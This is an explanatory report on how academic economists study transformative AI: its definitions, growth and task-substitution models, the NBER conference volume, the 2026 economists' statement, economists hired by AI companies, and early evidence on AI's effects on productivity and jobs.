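# How academic economists treat transformative AI and its long-run risks

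## What do economists mean by transformative AI, and what tools do they use to study it?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence capable enough to change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AI has not yet had an effect that large, so the economists who study transformative AI work mainly with models. They take the standard theory of economic growth, assume that machines can do most or all of the work people now do, and calculate what would follow for output, wages and, in some papers, human survival. A largely separate group of economists measures how existing AI systems affect productivity and jobs. Both groups use the same basic concepts, and much of their disagreement is about the values of a few parameters.

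### Competing definitions

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution goes back to Holden Karnofsky, writing for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2016, and it is still the common way to introduce the subject. In July 2026, as McKendrick (2026) reported in Forbes, a group of economists said in a public statement that AI could bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. But the comparison is loose as a definition, because the Industrial Revolution took generations and historians still argue about when it began.

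According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) blog summary of *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) count AI as transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) to at least three to five times its historical average. TFP is output per unit of combined labour and capital. The definition applies whether the growth comes from new products, cheap and abundant cognitive labour or new ways of organising firms. Economists who start from it will want to know which statistics would change first and what might slow the growth. Its drawback is that a growth rate can confirm a transformation only after it has begun. The agenda's 2024 draft, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, acknowledges that no single indicator will mark a sharp boundary and lists dozens to watch, from the computing power that AI developers use to long-term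 interest rates.

Another approach defines transformative AI by how much human work machines can replace. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023; revised 2025) reviews the theoretical literature on systems that can automate "essentially all work". Its formal criterion is slightly weaker: AI is transformative once it makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. The review examines what would then happen to growth, wages and workers' share of income. Its definition partly determines the answer about growth, since in standard models an economy whose capital can expand output without more workers nearly always grows much faster. Trammell and Korinek decline to say how probable any of their scenarios is, so a sceptic can accept their reasoning and still doubt that such machines will arrive soon.

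The third definition comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who prefers the term "powerful AI". His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and carries out tasks lasting days or weeks without supervision. Its owners could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. His summary, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", became the working assumption of a conference that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main American network of academic economists, held at Stanford in September 2025. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that they asked contributors to suspend disbelief, assume that such a technology exists, and work out what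 it would mean for their own fields.

That assignment leads economists to ask what the geniuses would still lack. Amodei borrows an idea from economics to make the point. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He therefore proposes to study the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence adds when everything else stays fixed. He expects the limits to include the speed of physical experiments, missing data, laws and habits. Several conference papers take the same approach. In one, by Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, firms underuse their new geniuses at first because managers designed existing workflows to avoid the hard problems that geniuses are good at.

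AI could meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. Amodei's system has no body, though it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, so it would not by itself do all work. A country of geniuses held up by slow clinical trials and a shortage of electricians might fall well short of tripling productivity growth. Productivity growth could also triple while people still did a fair part of the work. Two economists who disagree about whether transformative AI is near may therefore mean different things by the term. The word "transformative" has also been used for much smaller changes. In an earlier version of their review, Trammell and Korinek found that the consulting firm Accenture had used it in 2016 for a doubling of growth rates in rich countries.

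### GDP, productivity and the 2 percent trend

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything an economy produces for final use in a year. Dividing it by hours worked gives labour productivity. Labour productivity can rise because workers have more equipment, which economists call capital deepening. Total factor productivity (TFP) is meant to exclude that effect. RAND, the American research organisation, describes it as the residual, the growth left over after accounting for extra hours and extra capital.

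The calculation is short. If $g_Y$, $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, and $\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, then TFP growth is

$$g_A = g_Y - \alpha g_K - (1-\alpha) g_L .$$

Suppose output and capital both grow 3 percent a year, hours grow 1 percent, and capital receives a third of income. TFP growth is then 3 − 1 − 0.67, or about 1.3 percent. Output per hour grows 2 percent, and capital deepening accounts for the difference. Workers receive the remaining two thirds of national income, and this fraction, $1-\alpha$, is called the labour share. Economists use it to study who gains from growth.

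These illustrative figures are close to the long-run experience of the United States, where output per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year since the late nineteenth century. Electrification, the car and the computer did not shift the trend for long. Trammell and Korinek treat this steady growth as one of two "Kaldor facts", named after the economist Nicholas Kaldor, who observed in 1957 that growth rates and the labour share both stay roughly constant over long periods. Growth theorists built their standard models to reproduce those facts. But growth was far slower before the Industrial Revolution, and Trammell and Korinek see no reason to insist that it cannot speed up again. Their view is reasonable, though one past acceleration is weak evidence about another.

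Small differences in growth rates compound into very large differences in outcome. NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek's summary of his own research, says living standards in advanced economies have risen about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution. The last column below uses that rise as a yardstick.

| Annual growth | Years to double | Size after 10 years | Size after 30 years | Years to grow twentyfold |
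|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 151 |
| 5% | 14 | 1.6 times | 4.3 times | 61 |
| 10% | 7 | 2.6 times | 17 times | 31 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 14 times | 2,600 times | 11 |

At 30 percent annual growth, the economy would repeat the whole material gain of the industrial age in the time a child spends at school. Some writers use that rate as their threshold for transformative AI, and economists usually call growth of 20 to 30 percent or more explosive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues set a much lower threshold. With the shares used above, tripling TFP growth from 1.3 percent would raise growth in output per hour to about 6 percent once investment had caught up, and a fivefold rise would raise it to about 10 percent. Either rate would be unprecedented for a country at the technological frontier, but the economy would still take seven to twelve years to double.

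Economists who study present-day AI debate smaller changes than transformative AI would bring. Syverson (2026) considers a rise in annual productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent, which he calls substantial but hardly unprecedented. *Understanding AI and Productivity*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, an American policy institute, calculates that a decade of this faster growth would leave GDP per person 7 percent higher than otherwise.

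Whether a rise in growth lasts depends on the kind of innovation that causes it. A single invention raises growth while firms adopt it. Growth then returns to its old rate, though output remains higher than it would have been. Baily (2026) contrasts this with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving and prompting further inventions, and with "inventions in the method of invention", which make research more productive. Only AI of these latter kinds could meet a definition of transformative AI that requires sustained growth.

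GDP may also be a poor measure of transformative AI's effects. It misses much of the benefit of free digital services, and new goods complicate it in less familiar ways. A forum post, *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, constructs an economy in which full automation arrives together with a new good and measured GDP then grows at only 1.5 percent a year. The example is contrived, but it shows that full automation need not lead to fast measured growth, even if it does in most models.

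### Tasks and substitution

Most economic models of automation are task-based. In these models, output comes from many tasks, each performed by people or machines, and automation moves tasks from people to machines. How much this raises output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another.

Take a restaurant that needs two things done, cooking and waiting at tables, and suppose a machine makes the cooking ten times as productive while table service stays as it was. If every meal needs a fixed amount of both, the elasticity is zero and the restaurant serves no more meals than before. If customers will happily collect food from a counter, the elasticity is high and output rises a great deal. The usual formula for the cases in between, with the two tasks equally important, is

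$$Y = \left[\tfrac12 x_1^{\rho} + \tfrac12 x_2^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\varepsilon - 1}{\varepsilon},$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts of the two tasks and $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity. Raising $x_1$ from 1 to 10 multiplies output by 4.3 if the elasticity is 2, by 3.2 if it is 1, and by only 1.8 if it is 0.5. In this last case even infinitely fast cooking would no more than double output. Below one, in other words, the scarce task sets a ceiling, and economists call the inputs gross complements. Above one there is no ceiling and the inputs are gross substitutes.

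The same formula applies to labour and capital as a whole. Trammell and Korinek, relying on a survey of published estimates, put the elasticity of substitution between the two at one or below today. Firms can build more machines, but people remain the scarce input, so wages have risen along with output.

A task-based model also accounts for workers moving to other tasks, which the formula alone leaves out. When the restaurant automates its kitchen, the cooks can serve tables. Each round of automation concentrates workers on the fewer tasks that still need them, which eases the labor shortage there. Trammell and Korinek show that automation therefore works much like an increase in workers' productivity, and that if firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, output can grow at a constant exponential rate.

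A model in which people keep moving to tasks that haven't been automated gives one answer to a puzzle that Aghion, Jones and Jones raised in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They describe the last 150 years of economic progress as a process of automation, from steam and electricity to semiconductors, and ask how that fits with steady growth and a steady capital share for most of the twentieth century. The model also shows why counting automated tasks is a bad way to define transformative AI. The 2024 draft agenda mentions a proposal by the investor Vinod Khosla to define it as AI that can do 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs, but notes that people have probably already automated more than 80 percent of what workers did in 1800.

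The process changes if workers have no tasks left to move to. Machines and people then become perfect substitutes, and growth may accelerate. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who developed much of the task-based approach, stress that technology has always created new tasks as well as taking over old ones. Trammell and Korinek reply that human abilities are finite, so a machine that matched all of them could do the new tasks too. Their reply counters the idea that new tasks will protect human work for ever, but it has little bearing on the next twenty years, when machines may match only some human abilities.

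### Ideas as the source of growth

Automating research, like automating production, could speed up growth. To study this, economists need a theory of where technology comes from. They usually start from the premise that ideas are non-rival, meaning any number of people can use the same recipe or design at once. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes how one researcher's idea makes other researchers more productive, so growth can lead to more growth.

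In semi-endogenous growth theory, which Charles I. Jones set out in 1995, ideas get harder to find. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further percentage point of progress takes more effort than the last. The efficiency of semiconductors, for example, doubled roughly every 18 months for decades, but only because the industry kept hiring more researchers. On this theory, the steady 2 percent growth of the past century came from a growing research workforce, and growth would fade if the number of researchers stopped rising. Growth in the very long run would therefore depend on population.

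AI matters here because it could add researchers without population growth. Whether growth then keeps accelerating depends on whether the supply of artificial researchers rises faster than ideas get harder to find. Older "endogenous" theories hold that a fixed number of researchers can sustain constant growth. Some versions include other limits on growth, such as experiments that scientists must run one after another.

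All these models share a weakness, because economists built them to explain an economy growing at about 2 percent. *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warns that a simplification that is harmless in familiar conditions may determine the result far outside them. Such a simplification could leave out an obstacle to explosive growth or, equally, a way around one.

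### Valuing consumption, time and survival

Models of growth tell an economist how much people might have to consume. To decide whether a risk is worth running for it, one also needs to know how much the extra consumption is worth. Economists use a utility function, a formula that turns consumption $c$ into a measure of well-being. The standard one is

$$u(c) = \bar u + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma},$$

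with a logarithm in place of the fraction when $\gamma = 1$. The number $\gamma$, relative risk aversion, sets how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If consumption doubles, a further dollar is worth half as much as before when $\gamma$ is 1 and a quarter as much when $\gamma$ is 2. It also governs gambling. Offered a coin toss that might double her consumption for good, a person with $\gamma = 1$ would risk losing up to half of it; with $\gamma = 2$ she would risk no more than a third.

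When $\gamma$ is above one, utility has an upper limit, so even unlimited growth in consumption would be worth only a finite amount. With $\gamma = 2$, raising consumption from 1 to 2 adds half a unit of utility, and raising it from 2 to infinity adds only another half. With $\gamma = 1$, utility has no upper limit, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount.

Economists usually discount future well-being, reducing its weight at a rate $\delta$ per year. At 1 percent, well-being a century from now counts for 37 percent as much as the same well-being today; at 3 percent, it counts for 5 percent as much. The discount reflects both impatience and the chance of not being alive to enjoy that well-being. Many philosophers and some economists reject discounting the well-being of later generations out of impatience alone.

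Put utility and discounting together and they yield the Ramsey rule, after the mathematician Frank Ramsey. Someone who saves a dollar gives up consumption now and gets it back later with interest, at a time when she may be richer and need it less. She will save only if the interest makes up for both the delay and the lower need. In the simplest case, with no uncertainty, this gives

$$r = \delta + \gamma g,$$

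where $r$ is the interest rate after inflation and $g$ is the expected growth of her consumption. With $\delta$ at 1 percent and $\gamma$ at 1, expected growth of 2 percent goes with an interest rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 10 percent with a rate of 11 percent. People who expect to be much richer soon see little reason to save, and borrowers have to offer them more. Real interest rates are therefore a possible clue to what savers believe about future growth.

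Economists measure how much people value survival using the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay 100 dollars to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay 10 million dollars to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life would be 10 million dollars. Researchers infer this value from evidence such as the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. They use it to set $\bar u$, the part of utility that comes from being alive at all. The value of a statistical life also rises with income. With $\gamma = 2$, doubling consumption at least quadruples what a person would pay for a given small cut in risk, so richer societies have more reason to be careful.

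Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Trammell and Korinek describe it as the most extreme economic transformation, since economic activity would stop. They also observe that both believers and sceptics treat AI's capacity to speed up growth as a rough guide to its capacity for harm. Economists can use the value of a statistical life to price existential risk in the same units as growth, but this takes the concept far beyond the evidence behind it, which consists of surveys and wage data on small risks to individuals in a world that would continue without them. Wages include no premium for the risk of extinction, which would kill everyone at once and prevent all later generations from existing.

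## How much attention has academic economics paid to transformative AI?

Academic economists gave transformative AI little attention until recently, and it is still a small part of what they publish. Much of the work comes from a few people who also run the field's conferences and edit its books. Better-known economists joined them in 2025 and 2026, mostly to write about jobs, markets and taxes, but very few economists have written about human extinction.

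### From Hanson's model to the 2025 conference

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, built one of the earliest growth models with machine intelligence in a 2001 working paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. In his model, computers first take over the few jobs where their advantage is greatest, and wages rise because people still have to do the rest. Once computers do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices, while the economy grows at least ten times as fast as before.

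The NBER held its first conference on the economics of AI in 2017, sixteen years after Hanson's paper. Agrawal and colleagues now describe the resulting book, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda* (2019), as mainly about narrow AI, meaning systems that do one specific task well. One exception was the chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones, which considered what full automation would do to growth. Another was the closing remarks by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who thought there was little people could do that computers would not eventually do too. Agrawal read parts of those remarks aloud at the start of the 2025 conference.

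That conference took place at Stanford on 18 and 19 September 2025, and NBER lists the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Microsoft as its supporters. Brynjolfsson opened the conference by saying that economists "need to radically increase our attention to AI", and asked the authors to assume Amodei's "country of geniuses". The editors concede that the timing and feasibility of such systems are uncertain, but argue that a scenario with a non-zero probability and very large consequences deserves analysis.

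Sources give different dates for *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the book by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that came out of the conference. NBER's citation for the chapter by Hadfield and Koh (2025) gives 2025, but the book's bibliographic record gives 2026. A bookshop taking advance orders for the hardback expected it on 21 September 2026, so 2026 is the better date for the printed book.

### What the sixteen chapters cover

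Most of the chapters that Brynjolfsson and colleagues collected examine how abundant machine intelligence would change an established field of economics. Benjamin Jones, writing on research and development, argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would limit progress even with an unlimited supply of artificial researchers. Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz warn that GDP misses so much, including improvements in quality, that a government could make policy for a transformed economy using figures that barely reflect the change.

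Four chapters deal with markets and firms. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton start from the high fixed costs of AI, which favour a few large suppliers. A country that imports AI from a monopolist can end up worse off even if the AI raises productivity, because its workers lose their jobs and the supplier's prices absorb much of what its firms and consumers would have saved. Hadfield and Koh consider AI agents that buy, sell and negotiate for themselves, and that might collude more easily than people do. Peyman Shahidi and four co-authors return to Ronald Coase's explanation of why firms exist, which is that using a market takes time and effort. If searching and bargaining take almost no time or effort with AI agents, some of the reason for having firms disappears. Aaron Chatterji, Daniel Rock and Eduard Talamàs expect large companies to lose their advantage in expertise once any start-up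 can rent it, and expect companies to compete on data, relationships and physical assets instead.

The chapters on work and welfare cover a wider range of topics. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre estimate how well American workers could adapt if AI took their jobs. Many of the most exposed workers are well placed to adapt, but according to Agrawal and colleagues' summary, 7.2 million have high exposure and low capacity to adapt, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs. Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker. Betsey Stevenson asks what people would do with their lives if machines did most paid work, and compares them with women who had less housework once appliances arrived. Jens Ludwig and colleagues, who are more hopeful than most, describe algorithms that help people make the choices they would endorse on reflection.

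Two of the chapters on information start from well-known results in economics. Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people. Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig reply that AI may be able to extract that local knowledge and process it in one place, which would make centralised decisions more efficient and concentrate power. Joseph Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet extend a paradox Stiglitz formulated with Sanford Grossman: if markets pass on information perfectly, nobody can profit from gathering it, so nobody does. Similarly, an AI system that gives away the content of a newspaper's reporting may leave nobody willing to pay for reporters. In a third chapter, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan describe how algorithms could help scientists turn hunches into testable hypotheses.

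The book ends with policy, although NBER rules forbid its authors to recommend any. Korinek and Lee Lockwood work out how governments could raise money once wages shrink as a tax base. They consider shifting to consumption taxes and later taxing autonomous AI systems. In the final chapter, Charles Jones, who also co-wrote the 2019 growth chapter, asks how much society should spend to reduce AI's existential risk.

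His chapter is the only one of the sixteen about extinction. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the chapters on market concentration, centralised decisions and degraded information also show how AI could go catastrophically wrong. Those harms could be severe, but judging by the editors' summaries, none of these chapters models the end of humanity or anything as permanent. The publisher's description of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' volume lists "even possible existential risks to humanity" last among the challenges, which fairly reflects how little of the book is about them.

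Not every author followed the assignment. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, wrote in his notes on the conference that about half the papers discussed existing capabilities. The editors' summaries make his estimate plausible. For example, Manning and Aguirre's index describes the present American workforce, and an algorithm can help someone choose well without being exceptionally intelligent.

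### Surveys, agendas and a rough count

Literature surveys show a similar divide. Trammell and Korinek's review is about full automation but treats extinction only briefly. Among surveys of AI economics in general, Laura Abrardi, Carlo Cambini and Laura Rondi's *Artificial Intelligence, Firms and Consumer Behavior* (2022) is mainly about machine learning and its effects on labour markets, companies, consumers and competition. For the International Monetary Fund, Mariarosaria Comunale and Andrea Manera (2024) reviewed research on growth, employment, productivity and inequality, along with regulation on subjects from privacy to national security. Extinction is not among the stated topics of either survey.

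The research agenda of Brynjolfsson and colleagues gives catastrophe more room. Its nine "Grand Challenges" are growth, innovation, income distribution, decision-making power, economic relations between states, the flow of information, safety, well-being and the transition itself. Extinction falls under "safety risks", so it nominally shares one of the nine challenges with other dangers. The agenda was published in 2025 as an NBER working paper and then in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. Brynjolfsson and his two co-authors are also among the editors of another collection, the second volume of *The Digitalist Papers*, which according to Wladawsky-Berger appeared in December 2025 with 21 essays on the economics of transformative AI.

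An article by The Economist, republished by Hindustan Times as *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists*, gives a rough count of papers. Two months into the covid-19 pandemic, close to a third of NBER working papers dealt with it in some way. Three and a half years after the launch of ChatGPT, the share on AI was rising, but not especially fast. Even in 2024 the NBER published more papers about covid than about AI, and in 2026 it was likely to hold more conferences on health care than on AI. The count includes all AI papers, from chatbot experiments to models of explosive growth, so the share on transformative AI must be smaller.

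Few economists write about transformative AI, but they include prominent ones. IDEAS/RePEc, a database that ranks economists, places Acemoglu first in the economics of AI and Brynjolfsson fifth. *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine *Exame*, places Korinek second.

### The case for studying the AI that exists

Part of the explanation is that AI has not yet produced the kind of data economists like to work with. Covid changed the world almost overnight, whereas, as Exame reports, average unemployment in the OECD's rich countries is about where it was when ChatGPT appeared, and GDP figures contain little that is specific to AI. Economists also tend to be sceptical of technological promises. Only 11 percent of the leading economists in a University of Chicago poll agreed that AI would substantially raise unemployment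 in advanced countries over the next decade. In a 2026 survey, academic economists expected less growth than AI researchers did, even in a scenario where AI advanced rapidly.

Economists who prefer to study observable AI do so partly out of habit, but they also have good arguments. If one of them compares firms before and after they adopt a chatbot, others can check the data and find any mistakes. Nobody can yet check a model of a machine-run economy this way, and its results depend heavily on its author's assumptions. For two centuries economists have told a worried public that machines would create work as well as destroy it, and so far they have mostly been right. Workers and governments also need answers about the systems now in use, whatever happens later. Some economists add that their field can offer little on extreme cases such as human extinction, because it studies how people allocate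 scarce resources.

This last argument is weak, because economists can ask how much it is worth giving up to avoid a catastrophe before one happens. The others are sound advice on method but do less to justify how the profession divides its time. Cunningham thinks there is a better than 10 percent chance that AI will exceed human performance on virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years, and says economists should treat this as urgently as a world war or a pandemic. Someone who thought the chance was half that would still have reason to want more than a handful of people working on it.

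Joel Becker, Cunningham's colleague at METR, makes a blunter version of this case in *Economists, mobilize*, written as joelbkr. He says that studies of "yesterday's AI" are not a priority. He wants economists to ask how soon AI could sharply speed up AI research, how quickly something like superintelligence would follow, and what governments should do about it. He says that tenured professors at leading departments agree with him in private, and urges them to accept the risk that colleagues will think them cranks. But his list of useful projects begins with randomised trials of how much AI helps people with real technical work, followed by repeated surveys of such workers. These are ordinary empirical methods applied to a different question. The results could also help settle the parameters in growth models, such as how easily machines can replace people in a given task.

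### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026 the three editors of the NBER volume and Cunningham made a public appeal of a kind that NBER rules had not allowed in the book. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, had signed it by 13 July, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release, *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later the total was approaching 2,000, according to the newsletter Axios (2026).

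The signatories come from most parts of the profession and from outside it. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn...* names signatories including the Nobel laureates Acemoglu, Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke, as well as Jeff Dean of Google and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026) adds the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. Other signatories include Tyler Cowen, Jason Furman, the former IMF official Gita Gopinath and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) quotes Bengio separately calling for "collective, democratic choices" rather than leaving the outcome to market forces.

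The text is four sentences long. It says that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and then makes the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. It sets major gains in living standards against large-scale job displacement, the only risk it names, though the word "including" leaves room for others. It asks economists, policymakers and technology leaders to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people. It does not mention extinction. The best-known earlier statement on AI risk, which the Center for AI Safety published in 2023 and Bengio also signed, was a single sentence about extinction.

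The statement's wording is so cautious that readers can infer little about what a signatory expects. Acemoglu signed, although his best-known paper on AI implies modest gains in productivity. He reads the statement as a call to redirect the technology, since he regards the pursuit of artificial general intelligence as "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". Someone who expects explosive growth could sign the same four sentences for a quite different reason. The statement is evidence that many economists now think the subject deserves serious work, but not that they forecast a transformation.

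John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected to the call for action itself. He wrote that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and he was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. His objection has some merit, since the statement contains no specific policy proposal and its organisers stress how little anyone knows. Cunningham himself compared the present situation to driving in fog. But the statement is also a call to "understand the economics of transformative AI", and knowing so little is a reason to start that work sooner.

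### Economists at AI companies

Several of the people who built this field now work for companies that build AI. Korinek helped organise the statement while on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic, where he leads research on how transformative AI could change economic activity. He had earlier sat on the company's Economic Advisory Council, according to Brookings' *Anton Korinek*. Hitzig joined Anthropic in the same round of hiring. Charles Jones has gone on leave from Stanford to join the company's research arm, The Anthropic Institute, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. He also co-leads the task force, which advises the Federal Reserve on productivity and jobs. Exame reports that OpenAI hired Chatterji as chief economist and that Google DeepMind hired Alex Imas of the University of Chicago. Bernanke has joined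 Anthropic's trust, which the company describes as an independent body that holds it to its mission.

At least four contributors to the NBER volume have therefore worked for AI companies, including Jones, who wrote its only chapter on extinction. He presented that work in September 2025, before he took leave. The other two editors also have outside interests, which NBER publishes. Agrawal holds shares in technology companies and sits on the boards of two firms, and Brynjolfsson's laboratory at Stanford gets some of its funding from industry.

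AI companies attract economists partly with pay and partly with data on how people use AI, which outsiders mostly cannot see. Exame reports that fairly junior positions at these companies can pay $300,000 a year or more, and that senior researchers can earn up to $925,000. In *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, Tiku (2026) reports that Google and Anthropic hired three leading professors within about three months, and that some observers fear company backing distorts research. Acemoglu hopes that the companies do not want economists merely to promote their views or amplify the hype.

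A Financial Times column, published in Arabic by Al Bayan as *هل يسقط الاقتصاديون في فخ «المال والبيانات»؟* ("Do economists fall into the 'money and data' trap?"), points to a precedent from the previous technology boom, when European papers that relied on data from online platforms focused disproportionately on effects on consumers and less on matters such as workers' rights. The column also reports the counterarguments that economists on leave have academic reputations to protect and that, according to Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, committing to a method in advance stops the company from hiding unwelcome results.

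The direction of any bias is unclear. An AI company might gain from forecasts of enormous growth, which attract investors, or from reassurance about jobs, which calms voters. Economists who already expected a transformation are probably also the most likely to accept jobs at these companies, in which case their views came before the job. Outsiders usually cannot rerun studies that use a company's private records, so bias is a greater danger there than in the growth models, whose equations and assumptions readers can check.

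## What does the evidence on productivity and jobs show so far?

Existing AI systems speed up many individual tasks, but the gains in finished products are much smaller. Economists have found no widespread job losses. Employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen behind, though economists disagree about whether AI is the cause. American productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, but that period began three years before ChatGPT was released.

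### From faster tasks to finished products

The early studies of chatbots looked at single tasks. In 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang tested ChatGPT on professional writing, and Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied an AI assistant for customer-support staff. Both teams found large productivity gains, especially for less experienced workers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports that most later estimates for single tasks lie between 15 and 50 percent. One exception is a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, in which experienced open-source programmers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI tools.

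Newer studies track work beyond a single task. Software suits them well because programmers took up AI early and their tools record each stage of production. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within a year by using AI. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are packages of code changes that programmers submit for review before the changes enter the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and the company reached its target in the tenth month.

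But that rise includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design. They compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent. Output rose by only about 12 percent when a developer first used AI, and the rest of the gain built up with use.

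The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. A simpler version of the model, which averages over all the months after adoption, gives a gain of 42 percent. Two alternative methods that compare adopters only with people who have not yet adopted give gains of 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. They may be right, but 1.46 is still one estimate within a wide range.

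Developers also had more code to check. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though code that nobody reverses can still be hard to maintain. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. The company put no limit on this spending and was keen on AI, so He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound for the industry.

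A pull request is still several steps away from a product that people use. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

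| Stage of production | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

So a seventeenfold increase in code leads to only 30 percent more releases. People still have to decide what to build, review the changes and prepare a version for users, and Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between the AI's output and this human work. In the two-task formula used earlier for the restaurant, an elasticity of 0.25 means that doubling the productivity of one task raises total output by 21 percent, and making it infinite raises total output by only 26 percent. Their model has more stages, but the human work limits the final gain in the same way.

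Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps since mid-2025 in four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the three months after launch. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The data do not cover software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

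Estimates for programmers also depend on how heavily they use AI. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which covers 160,000 developers, estimates that AI writes 29 percent of Python functions in the United States and that this raises code contributions by only 3.6 percent. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90 percent of pull requests carried an AI label by the end of the study.

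### Employment and young workers

If AI saves time at work, it might also change pay, hours or the number of jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, looked for such changes in Denmark by linking a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, journalists, accountants and teachers. The study compared chatbot users with non-users, before and after the tools arrived, and found no effect on average earnings or hours. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's launch.

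Even so, much had changed inside the workplaces. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff, 93 percent of workers had used one and 19 percent reported saving more than an hour a day. Eighty-five percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some had new tasks, such as checking the AI's output. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, but there were too few of them to affect the average. Humlum and Vestergaard did not measure output, so their data would not show a productivity gain if workers did more in the same hours for the same pay.

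Programmers are a harder test because they use AI so much. In *AI and Coder Employment*, a Federal Reserve Board staff study, Crane and Soto (2026) followed coding-intensive occupations, which account for about 3.7 percent of workers according to The Decoder, in the monthly American household survey. Employment in these occupations kept growing, but much more slowly than before ChatGPT. Part of the slowdown could come from weakness in the industries that hire programmers, so Crane and Soto calculated how employment would have changed if coders had stayed a constant fraction of each industry's workforce. Most kinds of industry weakness should leave that fraction unchanged. After this adjustment, coders' employment growth was still about 3 percentage points a year lower than before ChatGPT, which suggests that something affected programmers in particular.

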